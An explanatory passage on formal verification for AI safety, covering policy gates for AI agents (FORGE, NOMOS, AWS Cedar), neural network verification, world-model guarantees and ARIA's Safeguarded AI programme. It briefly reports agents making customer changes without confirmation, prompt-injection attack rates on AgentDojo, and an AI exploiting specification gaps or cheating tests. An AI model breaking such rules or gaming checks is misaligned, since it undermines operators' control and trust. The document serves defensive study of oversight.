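*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that guarantees an action never runs if the policy denies it, as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events faithfully. FORGE uses rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases, and keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. It can therefore refuse an external email influenced by both an untrusted document and a secret file, even if each step looked harmless. The guarantee follows from the design, not from a machine-checked proof of the software.

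On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in data, FORGE's rules about the origin of each action cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but ordinary task completion also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. On τ²-bench, though, average success across three leading models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. Refusing an action that breaks a rule can improve task success when that action would also have made the task fail.

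*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses how to translate a written policy into formal rules. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, and an ordinary program checks whether they can work with the available tools. The paper found that 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop were structurally defective. One rule required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the login tools. Even a gate formally verified to enforce its rules would have enforced this one, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

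A rule can pass structural checks and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a phone company's policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. An operator can run such a replay before deployment without calling a language model.

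Yu and colleagues measured compliance using a separate set of rules written by hand. Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed airline records, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. More than half of the remaining retail violations were of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. Most violations without the gate were changes that the customer had not confirmed. Sankar and colleagues could not count such changes in their unguarded runs, so the true number of forbidden calls in those runs may be much higher than their minimum of 33.

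Yu and colleagues also counted how often agents completed a task without breaking any of these rules. In retail, this share rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, while the share of tasks completed with or without a violation fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. An agent can sometimes complete a task by breaking a rule, so some of the successes lost with a gate may be ones the operator would not have wanted. The retail gain almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes.

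| System | What is proved or checked | When | Does a model take part at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | Proof that decisions match the formal policy | When the operator builds the policy | Not in the decision, though a model simulated customers' confirmations in the tests |
| VeriGuard | Proof that the policy program meets its stated conditions | Before deployment | Yes, it fills in the program's inputs |
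| FORGE | No machine-checked proof; the monitor evaluates the policy for each action | Before each action | Only if the policy uses a classifier |
| NOMOS | Structural check that each rule can work with the available tools | When NOMOS compiles the rules, and partly again when the gate loads them | No |

All four keep the policy fixed while the agent works. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a language model propose new rules after deployment in response to mistakes. A verifier accepts a change only if the rules are well formed and never give opposite answers for the same event, and a new rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it. The guarantees don't cover the first step, in which a language model translates each event into a standard form. Rules that don't conflict can also still be wrong.

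### Commercial use

In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a gate for AI agents generally available (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers can write policies in ordinary language, which the service converts into Cedar, AWS's policy language. According to AWS, the gate blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it, but it covers only calls that go through AWS's gateway.

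Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of its decision procedure in Lean and proved properties of it. According to CNCF, the foundation that now hosts Cedar, one of these properties is that a denial always overrides a permission. Customers use a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare this program with the model on millions of random inputs and, according to Lean's website, release a new version only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date. The proofs therefore cover the model, and the evidence that the Rust program matches it comes from testing.

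AWS faced a similar problem when it replaced the system that decides who may access its cloud services with a verified version. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers compared results on about 10¹⁵ samples from actual use to make sure that the specification matched the old system's behaviour. Few operators of AI agents have a trusted older system to compare with, let alone that many decisions.

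A verified decision can also be too narrow. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an example Cedar rule that lets a refund agent issue refunds below 200. The gate originally checked each request separately, so such a rule could not limit the total refunded. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes later additions, including limits on how often an agent can act and policies that depend on earlier actions.

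## What can be proved about a model itself and about its effects in the world?

The proofs about gates cover the software around a model, so the model itself can still be wrong as often as before. Other researchers try to prove that a neural network never gives an unacceptable output, or that an AI system's actions will not have unacceptable effects. Proofs about outputs are feasible for small networks and simple properties. Proofs about effects need a mathematical description of the world, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write one that is good enough.

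### Covering every input in a region

A test shows that a network gives an acceptable output for one input. Neural network verification shows this for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. If f is the network, R the region and S the set of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

f(x) is in S for every x in R.

Take a network with two inputs, where x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.2. Its two hidden units apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

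h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose the output y is acceptable if it is positive. The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity, one layer at a time:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h₁ lies in [0.2, 0.5].
2. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies in [−0.5, −0.2]. It is always negative, so h₂ is 0.
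3. The output y = h₁ − 2h₂ therefore lies in [0.2, 0.5].

The output is positive throughout the region, so the property holds.

Such a proof gives an upper bound on the failure probability p = Σ P(x) q(x). Because q(x) is zero inside the region, p can't exceed the share of actual inputs that fall outside it. To show in this way that the invoice agent fails on at most five payments in a million, a proof would have to cover all but five in a million of the invoices the agent receives.

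### When the bounds are too loose

Interval propagation can fail to prove a property that is true. Consider a network with one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, where

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.1), y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y is exactly 0.1 for every x in the region. But the method computes only that h₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and h₂ in [0.3, 0.5], so its interval for y is [−0.1, 0.3]. The lower end of that interval combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although no single x produces both. The interval includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

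One remedy is to split the region into pieces. For a piece of width w, the method bounds y between 0.1 − w and 0.1 + w, so four pieces of width 0.05 are enough to prove that y is positive. This works for networks with few inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into four gives 1,024 pieces, but a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, which would give 4³⁰⁷² pieces, far too many to check.

Another remedy is to track formulas as well as numbers. In the example, h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 0.1, so x cancels and y is exactly 0.1. This method is exact as long as the input to each ReLU keeps the same sign throughout the region. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 1, the verifier has to approximate, for instance by using the straight line that rises from 0 to 1 over that range as an upper bound on ReLU. The line overstates the unit's output by up to 0.5. The verifier can remove this error by treating positive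 and negative inputs as separate cases, but 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

Good verifiers skip most of these cases by discarding a whole group as soon as the bounds on that group prove the property. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with this kind of search (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

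### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The best-known early proofs, from 2017, concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. A property might require that a network never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition still uses these properties, now with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

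In 2026 the competition had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. A few of the tasks show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A safety condition holds in every state within set bounds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the same label |
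| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable for a range of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label stays the same when selected pixels change |

The largest network was the same size a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The smallest language model in the LEANGUARD tests has about six times as many parameters as that network, and the largest has nearly 200 times as many. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of pictures correctly.

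The properties also differ in how much of a system's actual use they cover. A proof about a controller can cover every state the machine should ever be in, whereas a proof about an image classifier usually covers only tiny changes to one photograph. Such a proof shows that the classifier is stable near a tested case, but it hardly lowers the bound on p, because a future photograph will almost never fall within that region.

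Even these local proofs can require a less accurate network. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, and Ladner and colleagues report results for one trained this way on a standard set of small pictures. It classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. For a similar network that had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 verification tasks had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

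The verifier can also be wrong. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch faulty tools, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but awards only ten for a right one. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so the actual result may differ from the verified one in cases very close to the boundary. For larger networks, some tools instead use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

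A proof about a network alone also doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid each other. It covers one piece of advice at a time, but a collision depends on how the aircraft respond and on the network's next advice. Sasaki's *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* describes a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, in which the verifier analyses the network together with the system it controls.

### Why "the output is harmless" is hard to state

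For an image classifier, "the label stays the same" means that one output number stays larger than the others, which software can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" can't be translated into a similarly checkable condition. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the text, since "take two tablets" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

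A developer could use a second network to score replies for harm, and try to prove that the score is always low. The proof could hold even if some replies were harmful, because the second network might wrongly give them low scores. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitute measures often track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a system optimises for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

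Specifying which inputs the proof should cover is also hard. A change of 1/255 in each pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no simple box contains only those that mean the same thing. The sentence classifier in the competition avoids this problem by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier examines the smallest box that contains a set of rewordings of the original sentence. The proof does not cover the model that produced the numbers, and another rewording might fall outside the box.

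A chatbot's reply adds another difficulty because each randomly drawn token becomes part of the model's next input. A guarantee about the reply has to cover every sequence the model might draw, or bound the total probability of the bad ones.

Some useful properties are easy to state exactly, such as that every payment must go to an account on the approved list. A gate can check this for each payment, which is much easier than proving that the model will never choose an unapproved account.

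### A proof about the world needs a model of it

The approved list may itself be out of date. What the operator really wants is that no payment reach an account that the supplier doesn't control, which is a claim about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods for such claims, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
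- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an automated car and the car in front are both travelling at 10 metres per second. The specification is that they never touch. In the world model, the car in front can brake at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared, and the automated car starts to brake within half a second, at 5 metres per second squared.

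The automated car then travels at most 5 metres before it brakes and 10 metres while braking, or 15 metres in all. The car in front travels at least 6.25 metres before it stops, so a gap of 8.75 metres is enough as long as the driver in front brakes within the limit. If worn brakes slow the automated car at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 23.75 metres. The original proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this car because it assumes stronger brakes.

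The world model in this example allows the other driver a set of behaviours instead of predicting one, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people, whom nobody can model both accurately and transparently. Its drawback is excessive caution. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out anywhere at any moment, the car may never be able to move.

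Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on scales, from which these are examples:

| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
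| Specification | Judges rate safety by intuition | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A valid bound or proof that people can read and check |

They also accept several forms of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the world model. A weaker one is a valid upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If neither is available, they allow an estimate that converges to such a limit as computing time approaches infinity. This estimate is of little use to an operator who can't tell how far off it still is. For strong guarantees, they require a verifier that can quantify what remains unchecked after a finite time.

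All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in it. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system should meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The repeated-use formula applies here too, but to errors in the world model instead of errors by the agent. To guarantee a 99% chance that a million payments are all safe, the operator would need ε to be about 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million steps without an error to show this from observation alone. A proof therefore helps most when engineers have some other reason to trust the world model, such as well-tested physics or a set of behaviours so broad that reality is unlikely to fall outside it.

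### Checking each action against several world models

The data often fit more than one world model. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, and colleagues have suggested bounding the probability of harm before each action, using every model that is still plausible. Their method starts with Bayesian inference, which assigns each model T a probability P(T | D) given the data D.

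Suppose a supplier sends notice of a new bank account, and the invoice operator has three models of how common forged notices are. The operator will accept a risk of up to 0.2%.

| Model | Weight given the data | Chance that this notice is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries are very rare | 90% | 0.01% |
| Forgeries are uncommon | 8% | 0.1% |
| A wave of fraud is under way | 2% | 5% |

The weighted average of the three chances is 0.12%, so an agent that relied on the average would pay. The cautious method takes the highest chance among models with a weight of at least, say, 1%. That chance is 5%, so the method blocks the payment. If the next 14 notices all turn out to be genuine, the weight of the third model falls just below 1%, the highest chance among the models that still count drops to 0.1%, and payments to new accounts can resume.

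The average can be well calibrated and still be far too low if the fraud wave is real. The cautious bound holds even then, provided that the true model is on the list and has enough weight, which is hard to guarantee. If fraudsters start a new scheme just after the 14 genuine notices, the method will already have dropped the model that would have blocked the payment. A scheme that appears in none of the models would also get through.

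Real applications would need far more than three models, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact Bayesian inference is usually too slow. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights and sample plausible models, with estimates that should improve as the network gets larger or trains for longer. Until the size of the remaining error is known, the bound is estimated rather than proven.

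### What became of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme, directed by David Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. The programme's current budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

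The programme has since narrowed its aims. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems but let the existing teams finish, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people about medicine supply chains.

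*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

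ARIA ended its work on guarantees about the physical world before anyone could find out whether such guarantees are possible. The changes move the programme to a field where proof has already worked. Ammann cites an earlier American military project in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Software interacts largely with other software and hardware, which engineers can describe far more exactly than traffic or disease.

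### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, which can rarely describe the real world fully. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software for NASA's Perseverance rover was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

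Guarantees are even harder to provide when the possible harm involves living things. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a DNA synthesis machine could produce something dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating years of a human body's life. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker compares asking for such a guarantee to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

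One commenter on Dickson's post objects that this rebuts a stronger claim than the one that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of the body. The objection is convincing for known pathogens, but a list doesn't protect against new ones that aren't on it, and those worry people most about advanced AI.

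Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in three ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. An AI system that could carry out a complicated plan to seize control would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. And every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

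The argument from dangerous AI is the weakest of these. A system needs to find only one plan that works to do harm, and it can correct its mistakes along the way. A proof of safety has to rule out every harmful course of events in advance, which demands much more of the model. The point about openness is sound, but it shows only that a world model is no worse than the alternatives. The point about uncertainty holds if the designers know where their model is weak, but a hazard that nobody has thought of doesn't widen the error margin.

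Even a good model needs accurate information about the current situation, which can be hard to get. Dickson points out that mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. On a smaller scale, the invoice operator's model may correctly describe what happens when a fraudster controls an account, but the operator can't observe who controls it.

Users may also be unable to tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer can't easily check that every circuit matches the design, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is replying. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose building up from simple sensors and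 chips that can be proved to reveal tampering. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question.

Proponents also suggest replacing the network with ordinary code that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what it had learned into Python, and the researchers proved that the resulting algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof was possible because "correct addition" has an exact definition, which most tasks people give a language model lack.

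More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed the state of the field in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), states that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". It distinguishes verification from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Most of Dickson's objections concern validation, so a better verifier would not answer them.

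### What changes when AI writes the proofs

The main practical obstacle to formal verification has long been the effort of writing proofs. Ammann observes that this effort has tended to grow steeply as systems get larger, and expects AI to change that. In autumn 2026, teams of AI agents took only weeks to write machine-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups, two of the largest proofs in mathematics.

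Users of such a proof don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, because a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. This checking also makes proofs useful for training. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case.

If proofs took less work to produce, the invoice operator could verify the whole payment system, including the code that reads the approved list and the database behind it, instead of one small gate. The operator could also repeat the proof after every update. Unlike a record of successful payments, the new proof would apply fully to the updated version from its first day.

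The gain for neural networks is less certain. Much of the difficulty is the number of cases, which does not fall when the AI writes better. AI can still improve the tools. Over two months, two researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. AI can also search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a function that assigns a number to each state of a machine and provably falls until the machine is stable. Ammann hopes to use such certificates for neural networks that control physical systems.

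In mathematics, the statement to be proved is short, and experts agreed on it long before any AI tried to prove it. A payment system has no such statement until somebody writes one, and a proof shows only that the system meets what was written. Suppose an operator asks for a program that sorts a list of invoices by date, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI could quickly prove that it does. The operator should also have required that the output contain the same invoices as the input.

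Mistakes like this become more likely to matter as proof gets easier, because an AI that searches for any program that meets a specification will find the specification's gaps. According to Ammann, trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

A better proof can add little once those assumptions account for most of the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the software breaks its specification, a 1% chance that the specification omits a serious harm, and a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The chance that at least one of these problems exists is then at most 3%. A machine-checked proof might reduce the first figure to 0.01%, but that would lower the upper bound only to 2.01%.

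AI may also help with the other two figures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise specifications, and to look for cases where two candidates give different results. For the invoice operator, this search might find a supplier that has changed banks but whose old account is still on the approved list. One candidate rule would allow the payment and the other would block it, and the operator would have to decide which is right. The search can't reveal a harm that both candidates allow, because they give the same result in that case.
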